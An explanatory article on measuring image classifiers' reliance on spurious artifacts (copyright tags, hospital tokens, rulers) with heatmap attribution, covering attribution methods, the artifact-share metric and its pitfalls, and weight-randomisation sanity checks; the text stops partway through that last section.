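# Heatmap attribution on known artifacts as a measure of shortcut reliance

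## What does it mean to measure a shortcut with a heatmap?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "horse" or "car". A training algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. The classifier can therefore come to rely on anything that tends to appear with a label in those examples, even if it has no bearing on the label, such as a ruler beside a skin mole or a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A heatmap is meant to show which parts of a picture mattered to one prediction. It gives every pixel a score for its part in that prediction and displays the scores over the image. Researchers who know where the ruler or tag is can add up the pixel scores there and divide by the total for the image. They commonly use this fraction to measure how much a classifier depends on the ruler or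 tag.

### A horse classifier and a hospital classifier

The best-known case concerns horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare classifiers for 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) examined two of these classifiers, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes many small patches of texture as statistics and applies a linear rule to them. Overall, the network had a mean average precision (a score for how well a classifier ranks pictures, 100% being perfect) of 72%, against 60% for the Fisher vector classifier. On horses the two were nearly level, at 81.6% and 80.5%. Those two scores alone would suggest that both had learned about equally well what a horse looks like.

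In the deep network's heatmap, the high scores lay on the horse, while in the Fisher vector classifier's, almost all of them lay on a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, largely the same group, went back to the data in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) and found similar tags in about 20% of the horse pictures. The organisers had gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, where, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse pictures in particular often carried a copyright mark. Organisers and contestants had missed these marks for years.

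Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse.

The classifier can't have relied on the tag alone, because four in five horse pictures had no tag and it still reached 80%. When the group sorted the heatmaps of horse pictures into clusters, two clusters centred on the tag (one for upright pictures, one for wide ones), one on horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other riding-show equipment. So the classifier had several rules, and the tag decided its output for only some pictures. The heatmap showed the researchers where to look, and the edits showed that the output depended on what they found there. *Feature salience* (Clark,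 Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) has since questioned whether the bright corner of the heatmap was itself evidence of dependence.

Researchers call such cases "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in Berlin that seemed, in the early 1900s, to solve sums by tapping its hoof. A commission of experts watched Hans and was satisfied. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions to which they did not know the answer. Hans failed, because he had been reading the questioner's posture. Pfungst had changed the suspected cue but not the sum, as in the test that erases the tag from an image and leaves the horse.

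A medical case is messier and probably closer to what people meet in practice. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and also tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on the Indiana images. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

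A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-ray, scores 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on both hospitals together, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on test images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the internal test and was 0.641 on the Indiana test. The drop in Indiana is uncertain because that set had only 39 pneumonia images and the error ranges of its two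 AUCs overlap. The rise on the internal test is clear, and only the split of cases between the hospitals had changed.

The model recognized the hospital partly by a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the field of view. But when the team cut NIH images into a grid of 49 cells, 36 of the cells on average were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The team suspects differences in scanning, processing or file compression. A person can outline, erase and paste a corner token but can't do the same with a faint pattern spread across the whole image, and no fraction computed for the token would capture that pattern.

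### Artifact, shortcut and reliance

An *artifact* is an input feature unrelated to the task, such as the copyright tag or the metal token, whose location is known. A *shortcut* is a decision rule the model learns that works on the training data because an artifact occurs with a label there, and that fails once the two no longer occur together. The deep network, tested on the same tagged horses, apparently did not use such a shortcut. The researchers tuned it on the 2012 edition of the PASCAL photographs and the Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 edition. The network had also already been trained on a much larger and more varied collection, and Lapuschkin and colleagues credit that collection for the network's focus on the animals themselves.

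The definition of a shortcut as a rule follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a toy task. A small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but can only guess once the shapes move, because it learned their positions. Ordinary testing can't catch this because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and repeat the same coincidence. The horse classifier's 80% didn't reveal its shortcut for the same reason.

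A model *relies on* an artifact, or *uses* it, when its output changes as somebody adds, removes or alters the artifact and keeps all else the same. The *insertion test* puts this into a formula. Write f(x) for the model's score for one label on image x. Then the effect of the artifact on that image is

Δ(x) = f(x with artifact) − f(x without artifact)

and the average of Δ over many images that originally lacked the artifact says how strongly the model relies on it, for that label. The sports car is a single instance, with a Δ for "horse" large enough to overturn the answer. Erasing a tag that was there to begin with gives the same kind of difference from the other direction. The test does assume that a convincing artifact can go into the picture without disturbing anything else, and for the hospital signature nobody could do that. Zech and colleagues had to compare models trained on different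 patients instead of one model on two versions of an image, which is good evidence of reliance but a step removed from the definition.

### Present, readable, used

Three properties of an artifact are easy to confuse. It may be *present*, meaning visible in the image. It may be *readable*, meaning that one could tell from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) whether the artifact was there. And the model may *use* it, so that the output changes with it.

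Readability is easy to mistake for use. Researchers test for readability with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some fact from the activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three intermediate values, i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output gives these the weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first value will recover i + j perfectly, but overwriting that value would not change the output, because its weight is zero.

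The same thing happens in networks that weren't built to demonstrate it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each, to count shapes. In the last layers, probes on the patches containing shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from a picture with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the swap changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. So being able to read information at a given spot is neither sufficient nor necessary for the network to use it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

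In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue that even when the features in a network's second-to-last layer are enough to predict a patient's race, the final layer may weight them in a way that makes race irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The pneumonia case shows how easily the distinction gets lost. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps that highlighted the metal token came from this second network. Geirhos and colleagues describe the result as though the pneumonia classifier itself had learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy. The 99.9% figures show that a network can extract this information from the images. The AUC comparisons and the engineered training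 sets show that the pneumonia classifier used it.

The *artifact share*, the fraction of a heatmap's total attribution that lies on the artifact, is supposed to measure how much the model uses the artifact. It is practical because it requires a trained model, ordinary images and an outline of the artifact, and most attribution methods don't require a convincing edited version of every image.

### How the scores come about

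An *attribution method* gives each pixel (or each word of a text) a score for its part in one prediction. There are dozens of these methods, and they compute different things. Below, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and f(x) is again the score for one label.

The **input gradient** ∂f/∂xᵢ, usually taken as an absolute value, measures how fast the score would change if pixel i changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that it describes how the function behaves for similar images and does not explain the prediction itself. In a network that played the video game Breakout, the gradient was largest next to the ball, where a ball would have changed the score most, and smaller on the ball itself.

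**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the pixel's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) points out that this amounts to treating the network as a linear function. A pixel with value zero, which normally means black, gets a score of zero however the network uses it.

Both methods go wrong when the score has levelled off. For example, suppose a model's input is a single pixel and its score is twice the pixel's brightness, capped at 1. At full brightness the slope is zero, so both methods assign the pixel zero, even though blacking it out would lower the score from 1 to 0.

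**Integrated gradients**, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by starting from a *baseline* x′, an image meant to stand for "nothing there", often plain black. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and averages the slope along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-pixel model, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the pixel is credited with the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. Where a pixel already equals its baseline value, the first factor is zero, so the black markings of a ruler get a score of zero against a black baseline.

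**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** produced the horse heatmaps. It takes the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron j splits its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to neuron j (its activation times the connecting weight), and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 and the neuron has a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores sum to f(x). In practice people use variants of this rule. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by something near zero, but the scores then no longer sum exactly to f(x). LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution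 methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that LRP-ε equals the input times a modified gradient, so black pixels score zero under LRP-ε too.

**Grad-CAM** uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of coarse maps Aᵏ, each responding to a learned pattern. It weights each map by wₖ, the average slope of the score with respect to that map, then adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ). The resulting heatmap is blurry. Zech and colleagues used a close relative of this method, and in a network like theirs, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a map of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, which may well be bigger than the artifact.

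**Occlusion** is the simplest method. It replaces a pixel or patch with a baseline value and records the drop in the model's output, f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced). If the patch is the artifact, this is the reverse of an insertion test, except that a grey or black square replaces the artifact instead of what the image would have shown there.

**SHAP** uses the Shapley value from game theory. The score of feature i is the average change in f when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the image's features one at a time. There are usually too many orders to compute them all, so practical versions sample them, group pixels into regions, or, in Gradient SHAP, average integrated gradients over many baselines.

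Even flawless versions of these methods can disagree. Suppose a classifier gives "horse" a score of 1 whenever a picture contains a horse *or* a tag, and 0 otherwise. In a picture with both, occluding the tag alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives the tag 0. SHAP gives it ½, because the tag raises the score only when it is added before the horse, which happens in half of the possible orders. Inserting the tag into a picture of an empty meadow raises the score from 0 to 1, so Δ is 1. This classifier relies on the tag by the definition above, but whether we can detect that depends on the method and the picture.

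*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the mathematical guarantees of integrated gradients, including that a feature gets a score of zero if f does not depend on it at all. A nonzero score on the tag's pixels therefore proves that the output depends on those pixels. This is a weak conclusion, because an ordinary image network depends to some degree on nearly every pixel, and it would depend on that corner even if grass were growing there. So a nonzero score doesn't establish whether replacing the tag with grass would change the answer.

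### Two inferences

One of the two conclusions people draw from artifact shares is that a high share means the model relies on the artifact. For example, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance on the watermark of a horse picture for a standard deep network trained on the PASCAL photographs, and takes this to confirm the Clever Hans effect. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* goes further, claiming that in the extreme case the heatmap of a single test image can expose the misbehaviour.

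The other inference is that a low share means the model does not rely on the artifact. Bach and colleagues proposed heatmaps as a way to verify that a classifier bases its decisions on the right features. This inference matters most after a correction, when someone has retrained or edited a model to remove a shortcut, sees the share fall, and wants to conclude that the model no longer uses the artifact.

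A heatmap produces a false alarm when a high share of its attribution falls on an artifact the model does not rely on, and a miss when a low share falls on an artifact the model does rely on. A method prone to one error is not necessarily prone to the other. Counting either error requires models whose reliance on the artifact is known from something other than a heatmap.

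## How is the share of a heatmap on an artifact calculated?

The calculation needs a heatmap and an *artifact mask*, which is the set of pixels that belong to the artifact. Write rₚ for the score of pixel p, M for the mask, |M| for the number of pixels in it and N for the number of pixels in the whole image. The artifact share is

share = (sum of rₚ over the pixels in M) / (sum of rₚ over all N pixels)

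A big artifact gets a big share even from a heatmap that scores every pixel the same. The *area-normalised share* corrects for this by dividing by the fraction of the image that the mask covers:

area-normalised share = share / (|M| / N)

A value of 1 means that the artifact's pixels score no higher, on average, than the pixels of the image in general.

Most attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that lowered the model's output. How a researcher handles these scores can completely change the artifact's share.

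### An invented example

Suppose a photograph of a skin mole has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and a ruler covers 2,000 of them, or 4.0%. The positive scores in the heatmap add up to 10 and the negative scores to −4. On the ruler, the positive scores add up to 3 and the negative scores to −3.

| Scores counted | On the ruler | Whole image | Share | Area-normalised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 3 | 10 | 30% | 7.5 |
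| Absolute values | 6 | 14 | 43% | 10.8 |
| Net (positive plus negative) | 0 | 6 | 0% | 0 |

The 30% is the part of the evidence for the label that lies on the ruler. The 43% also includes evidence against the label. The 0% means that the two cancel on the ruler, for example because its white background raised the score and its dark markings lowered it by the same amount. A paper could report any of these as the share of relevance on the artifact, and its choice would affect whether a reader concludes that the classifier relies heavily on the ruler or ignores it.

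With integrated gradients, the net score has a definite meaning because the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If the baseline is the same photograph without the ruler, every pixel outside the ruler equals its baseline value and scores zero, so the scores of the ruler's pixels add up to exactly the Δ(x) of the insertion test. But the net share would be 100% for any ruler that changes the output at all, because dividing by the total removes the size of the effect.

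### From grading heatmaps to grading models

The oldest version of the measure comes from the study that found the horse classifier's copyright tag. Bach and colleagues wanted to know how much two classifiers drew on an object's surroundings, and they had a rectangular box around each object in the PASCAL photographs. They defined the *outside-inside relevance ratio* as

µ = (average score per pixel outside the box) / (average score per pixel inside the box)

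A high ratio means that the classifier uses a lot of context. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the deep network, with particularly high ones for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky. Because the ratio compares averages per pixel, it corrects for area. For the ruler's positive scores, it would be about 0.097. Some later papers call this the inside-outside ratio, which is confusing because a low value means that attribution concentrates inside the box.

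*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with the *inside-total ratio*, partly to avoid numerical problems at extreme box sizes (a box that fills the image leaves no pixels outside to average). This ratio is the positive relevance inside the box divided by the positive relevance in the whole image. A weighted version multiplies the ratio by the image's area divided by the box's area. The two versions are the same as the artifact share and the area-normalised share computed on positive scores, except that the box surrounds the object the model is supposed to recognise instead of an artifact.

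They used the ratio to find which variant of LRP gives the best heatmaps. This only works if the networks recognise objects by the objects themselves. To check this, they filled either the object's box or everything around it with average colours. Covering the object consistently lowered the score for the correct label more than covering the surroundings did. They therefore considered a heatmap better if it put more of its relevance in the box.

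Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, made the assumption safer by generating their own images. Each shows three to ten geometric solids on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere has. Only the sphere should matter to the answer, and the network got 98.2% of these simple questions right. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the fraction of the heatmap's total that falls on the sphere, which is the artifact share computed with an exact outline. *Relevance rank accuracy* is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels in the image that lie in the sphere's mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. It ignores the size of the scores beyond their ranking, so a few extreme pixels elsewhere can greatly lower the mass accuracy but barely affect the rank accuracy.

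A parallel line of work started from the *pointing game*, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, instead measured how much of the heatmap's "energy" falls in the object's box. This *energy-based pointing game*, also used in *SS-CAM* (2020), again divides the sum inside the box by the sum inside plus outside. Score-CAM keeps only positive values, so its own heatmaps require no decision about how to treat negative ones. On 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, Score-CAM put 63.7% of its energy in the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 44.7% for integrated gradients.

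To grade models, researchers then applied the same arithmetic to artifacts. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify skin lesions and reported their "artifact relevance", the fraction of relevance that falls on artifacts such as band-aids and rulers. Before any correction, VGG-16, a standard network, had 45.5% of its relevance on band-aids. Here a lower number is taken to mean a better model.

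Kohlbrenner and Arras took the model's behaviour as given and used this kind of measure to evaluate heatmaps, whereas Pahde and colleagues use it to evaluate the model and take the heatmap as given. A share of 45.5% could come from a network that relies on band-aids or from an attribution method that favours things that look like band-aids, and we can't tell which from the number alone. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) makes the corresponding objection to evaluating heatmaps this way, which is that a method that always favours the foreground will score well whatever the model does.

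The share depends heavily on the attribution method. For the same network, questions and masks, Arras and colleagues found an average mass accuracy of 0.85 with LRP and 0.09 with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with a grey baseline and 0.27 with a black one. They tuned each method to get its best result, so poor tuning doesn't explain the differences. If one paper reports a share of 30% and another reports 60% using a different method, that isn't evidence that the second model relies more on its artifact.

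### Signs and colours

Published measures cover all three rows of the table above. Kohlbrenner and colleagues count only positive scores. Clark and colleagues take absolute values and average them over the colour channels. They then divide the mean in the watermarked area (1,983 pixels) by the mean over the whole image, which gives the area-normalised share on absolute scores. *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, 2025) defines a "Rectangle Relevance Fraction" that sums the signed scores. Pahde and colleagues give no formula for artifact relevance in their paper, so it is unclear whether negative scores count towards the 45.5%.

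A share calculated from positive scores alone misses an artifact that counts against the label. Sztukiewicz and colleagues studied classifiers that predict whether a celebrity is smiling, trained on data that linked smiling to wearing a necktie. In the heatmaps for smiling people with neckties, the necktie area had strongly negative relevance, which they interpret as the model using the necktie as evidence against a smile.

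Net scores have a different problem. The share can be negative or exceed 100%, and a few images with extreme shares can dominate an average. For example, if the positive scores in an image add up to 10 and the negative ones to −9.9, the total is 0.1. An artifact with a net score of 1 then has a share of 1,000%, and one with a net score of −1 has a share of −1,000%.

Scores can also cancel earlier, within a single pixel. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, and most attribution methods score them separately. If the scores are 3, −2 and 0, their sum is 1, the sum of their absolute values is 5, and the sum of their squares is 13. Arras and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on how to combine channels, so they tried ten ways and reported the best result for each attribution method. Squaring generally gave the highest mass accuracy. It exaggerates differences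 between scores, which raises the share of whichever region has the highest ones. For example, scores of 3 and 1 make up 75% and 25% of their total, but their squares make up 90% and 10%.

Papers that use absolute values can still get different results, depending on when they take them. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) average the scores over a region and then take the absolute value, so that a region whose pixels all have the same sign ranks above one with mixed signs. Their procedure would give the ruler a score of zero, while that of Clark and colleagues, which takes absolute values first, would give it 10.8.

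### The label that the heatmap explains

A heatmap explains the score for one label, so the share can depend on which label is chosen. Suppose the classifier in the ruler example has two labels, malignant and benign, and the benign score is the malignant score with its sign reversed. With integrated gradients or gradient times input, switching the explained label reverses every sign in the heatmap. The positive scores now add up to 4, of which 3 lie on the ruler, so the share on positive scores rises from 30% to 75%, while the share on absolute scores stays at 43%.

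Kohlbrenner and colleagues always explain the true label, whatever the network predicted. Arras and colleagues explain the predicted answer and keep only the questions the network got right. For an artifact, the most sensible choice is probably the label it accompanied in the training data, because that is the score a shortcut would raise. Explaining the predicted label is riskier when someone compares a model before and after a correction. If the correction changes some predictions, the two heatmaps for each of those images explain different labels, and the share can change for that reason alone.

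The share can also depend on whether the heatmap explains a class's raw score or the probability that the network computes from the raw scores of all classes. Wang and colleagues used Score-CAM to explain the class "cat" in a picture of a dog and a cat. The heatmap highlighted both animals when they used raw scores, but separated the cat from the dog when they used probabilities.

### The mask

Kohlbrenner and colleagues' results show how much of a raw share can be plain area. A heatmap that scored every pixel the same would have an average inside-total ratio of 0.322 on the PASCAL photographs and 0.547 on ImageNet, where objects fill more of the picture. The simplest variant of LRP scored 0.480 on PASCAL and 0.632 on ImageNet, which looks like an improvement. After weighting by area, the scores were 2.13 and 1.35, so the order reversed. (The two collections also had different networks, so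 area is not the only difference between them.)

The area-normalised share isn't fully comparable across artifacts either, because its maximum depends on the size of the mask. If all the attribution falls on the artifact, the value is N/|M|, which is about 25 for the ruler and 100 for a tag that covers 1% of the image. A value of 10 for the tag means that 10% of the attribution falls on it, while a value of 10.8 for the ruler means 43%. It is better to report the share and the area, because readers can calculate the normalised share from them.

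The exact position of the outline can also matter. Attribution often peaks at edges, so an outline that is slightly too tight excludes the peak. Hinns and Martens therefore pad their masks by two pixels. If the ruler measures 40 × 50 pixels, padding every side increases the masked area from 2,000 to 2,376 pixels, or by 19%. A box, in contrast, includes too much. Bach and colleagues noted that the box around a slim aeroplane photographed at an angle during take-off contains a good deal of sky. Sztukiewicz and colleagues use an even less precise region, the same fixed rectangle in every picture, roughly where a necktie would be.

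Most masks come from a person who outlines the artifact or from software that pastes it in and records its location. Pahde and colleagues use a model instead. They collect images with and without the artifact and train a linear probe on one layer's activations a to distinguish the two groups. The probe gives a direction h in activation space. They multiply a by h element by element and use LRP to propagate the result back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap of what the probe responds to. Thresholding this heatmap produces the mask.

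Making the masks with LRP saves a lot of outlining, and masks made with one network can be used for all the others. But LRP then produces both the mask and the heatmap it is applied to. If LRP generally tends to score sharp edges highly, for example, those edges are more likely both to end up in the mask and to score highly in the heatmap, which would raise the share. The mask would also miss any parts of a band-aid that the probe doesn't respond to. Comparing two networks on the same masks is probably still valid, but I would not compare a share from these masks with one from a hand-drawn outline.

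### Averaging over images

A paper usually reports one share for many images, and there is more than one way to calculate it. Suppose one heatmap has a total attribution of 10, with 1 on the artifact, and another has a total of 1, with 0.9 on the artifact. Averaging the two shares (10% and 90%) gives 50%. Pooling the heatmaps, which means dividing their summed artifact attribution by their summed total, gives 1.9/11, or 17%. With LRP or integrated gradients, a heatmap's total rises with the model's output, so pooling gives more weight to images with high outputs.

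Averaging before or after dividing also changes the result when the share is divided by area. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report 2.13 for PASCAL, which they got by computing the ratio for each object and then averaging. Dividing their average share by the average box area instead gives 0.480/0.322, or 1.49. The first figure is higher because small objects can reach very high ratios.

The average share also depends on how images without the artifact are counted. Hinns and Martens distinguish *relative* aggregation, which averages only over the images where a region occurs, from *absolute* aggregation, which counts a zero for every image where it is missing. If a tag appears in 20 of 100 images and has a share of 40% in each, the relative average is 40% and the absolute average is 8%. The relative average is a better measure of what the model does when the tag is present.

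Researchers also leave out some images. Wang and colleagues dropped photographs whose object fills more than half the frame, and Arras and colleagues dropped images for which Grad-CAM returned an empty heatmap. The scores of individual heatmaps can also be far from the average. In Arras and colleagues' test, the mass accuracy of the plain input gradient averaged 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.35.

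Every share divides by the total attribution, so it can fall just because attribution elsewhere has grown. Sztukiewicz and colleagues offer two measures that avoid this division: the average drop in score per pixel inside the rectangle from the original model to the corrected one, and the fraction of pixels there whose score fell. But both measures depend on the scale of the model's output. Halving all of a model's raw output scores leaves its top label unchanged for every image but halves the heatmap, so both measures would show an improvement wherever the pixel scores had been positive.

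### Why overlap answers a different question

Some papers report *intersection over union* (IoU) instead of a share. The researcher picks a threshold, keeps the set H of pixels that score above it, and computes

IoU = (number of pixels in both H and M) / (number of pixels in H or M or both)

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely the highlighted region matches the mask. It suits people who want to use a classifier to locate objects, but a model can rely on an artifact without using all of it. Suppose a ruler's mask covers 2,000 pixels, the classifier recognises the ruler by 500 pixels at one end, and the whole heatmap falls on those 500. The share is 100%, but the IoU is 500/2,000, or 25%. A model that used only the border of a round sticker would have a similarly low IoU. Arras and colleagues reject IoU for this reason.

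The IoU can also overstate the ruler's share. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring pixels are exactly the ruler's, but they hold only 10% of the attribution, with the rest spread thinly over the picture. If the threshold is set just below their scores, the IoU is 100%. Relevance rank accuracy would also be 100%, since it too depends only on which pixels score highest.

### What software computes and what papers need to report

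Many researchers now compute these measures with Quantus, an open-source library with more than 30 metrics for evaluating heatmaps. Its tutorial notebook, *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*, lists the pointing game, top-K intersection and relevance mass accuracy among its localisation metrics. The Quantus documentation also describes an AUC metric, which compares the ranking of the pixels with the mask. By default, this metric keeps the signs of the scores and normalises the heatmap first.

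Users can change such settings, and good papers report the ones used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, reports switching off absolute values for every Quantus metric except one that measures robustness. If the signs are kept, a mass calculation gives the net share, unless the attribution method produces only positive scores or the user removes the negative ones.

Normalising a heatmap by dividing it by one number doesn't change the share, because the number cancels, but shifting the heatmap does. People often stretch heatmaps to run from 0 to 1 for display, which involves subtracting the lowest score from every pixel. If the lowest score in the ruler example is −0.01, this adds 0.01 to each of the 50,176 pixels. The net total then rises from 6 to about 508 and the ruler's total from 0 to 20, so the ruler's share is 3.9%, almost exactly its share of the area. The heatmap looks the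 same on screen, but the share now reflects little besides the size of the mask.

For somebody else to compare a figure with their own, a paper has to give:

- the attribution method with its settings, including the baseline and the layer where these apply
- the label explained, and whether the heatmap explains its raw score or its probability
- how the calculation treats negative scores and colour channels, in what order, and any rescaling
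- where the masks came from, any padding, and the fraction of the image they cover
- which images went into the average, how it was formed, and how widely the individual values vary

A single figure is hard to interpret. Hinns and Martens point out that an average attribution of 15 for a region means little until it is compared with another value, such as that of another region or another version of the model. For an artifact, the most useful comparison uses the same images, masks and settings on a *reference model*, whose reliance on the artifact is already established by other means.

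## Do heatmaps change when the model's weights are randomised?

The simplest reference model is a copy of the classifier with random weights (the parameters that training adjusts). The copy hasn't been trained on any labels, so it can't have learned that rulers are associated with melanoma. If its heatmaps put 28% of their attribution on the ruler and the trained classifier's heatmaps put 30% there, then nearly all of the 30% comes from the image, the network's architecture and the attribution method, and the figure is little evidence of what the classifier learned.

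Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this kind of comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). They had noticed that some heatmaps look much like the output of an edge filter, which involves no model, and concluded that looking at heatmaps is a poor way to judge them.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In their first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and computed a new heatmap after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers and left the others unchanged.

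In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They then compared the new network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

They used four measures of similarity:

| Measure | What it compares |
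|---|---|
| Rank correlation, signed | The order of the pixels from lowest to highest score |
| Rank correlation, absolute | The same order after dropping the minus signs |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Averages, spread and joint variation of the scores in small windows |
| HOG correlation | The directions of the edges in the two heatmaps |

Identical heatmaps score 1 on each measure, and a heatmap compared with random noise scores about 0.

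The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. *Guided backpropagation* hardly changed in the first test. This method computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes backwards through a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its heatmaps are much cleaner than those of the plain gradient, which made the method popular. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, hardly changed either. In one example, the researchers trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation heatmap was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

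A bug in the code caused part of this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that it kept both guided methods' heatmaps identical when the early layers changed. The bug may also have affected the X-ray example, since that network was random throughout. But when Sixt and colleagues used their own code and randomised the last layer, which turns features into a decision, guided backpropagation still gave the same heatmap.

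For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute rank correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several more randomisation steps. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value (or its difference from the baseline), so the image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the slopes are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also traced the similarity to this multiplication, and found that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text.

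### How a heatmap can redraw the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation produces a recognisable picture even for an untrained network. Their simplest case is a small convolutional network with random weights. Its first layer has many filters, each a small grid of random numbers. The network multiplies each filter with every patch of the image and sums the results. The ReLU lets a filter's response through only if it is positive, so only filters that happen to resemble a patch at least slightly respond to it. Guided backpropagation then adds up these filters with positive weights only. The filters otherwise differ at random, so their differences cancel in the sum and leave approximately a copy of the patch.

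The plain gradient adds up the same filters, but with weights that are negative as often as positive, so the resemblance also cancels out and the result is noise.

The copy is good because the filters are small. With filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about 1,000 are enough for an error below 0.1. In a network where every unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 small filters did.

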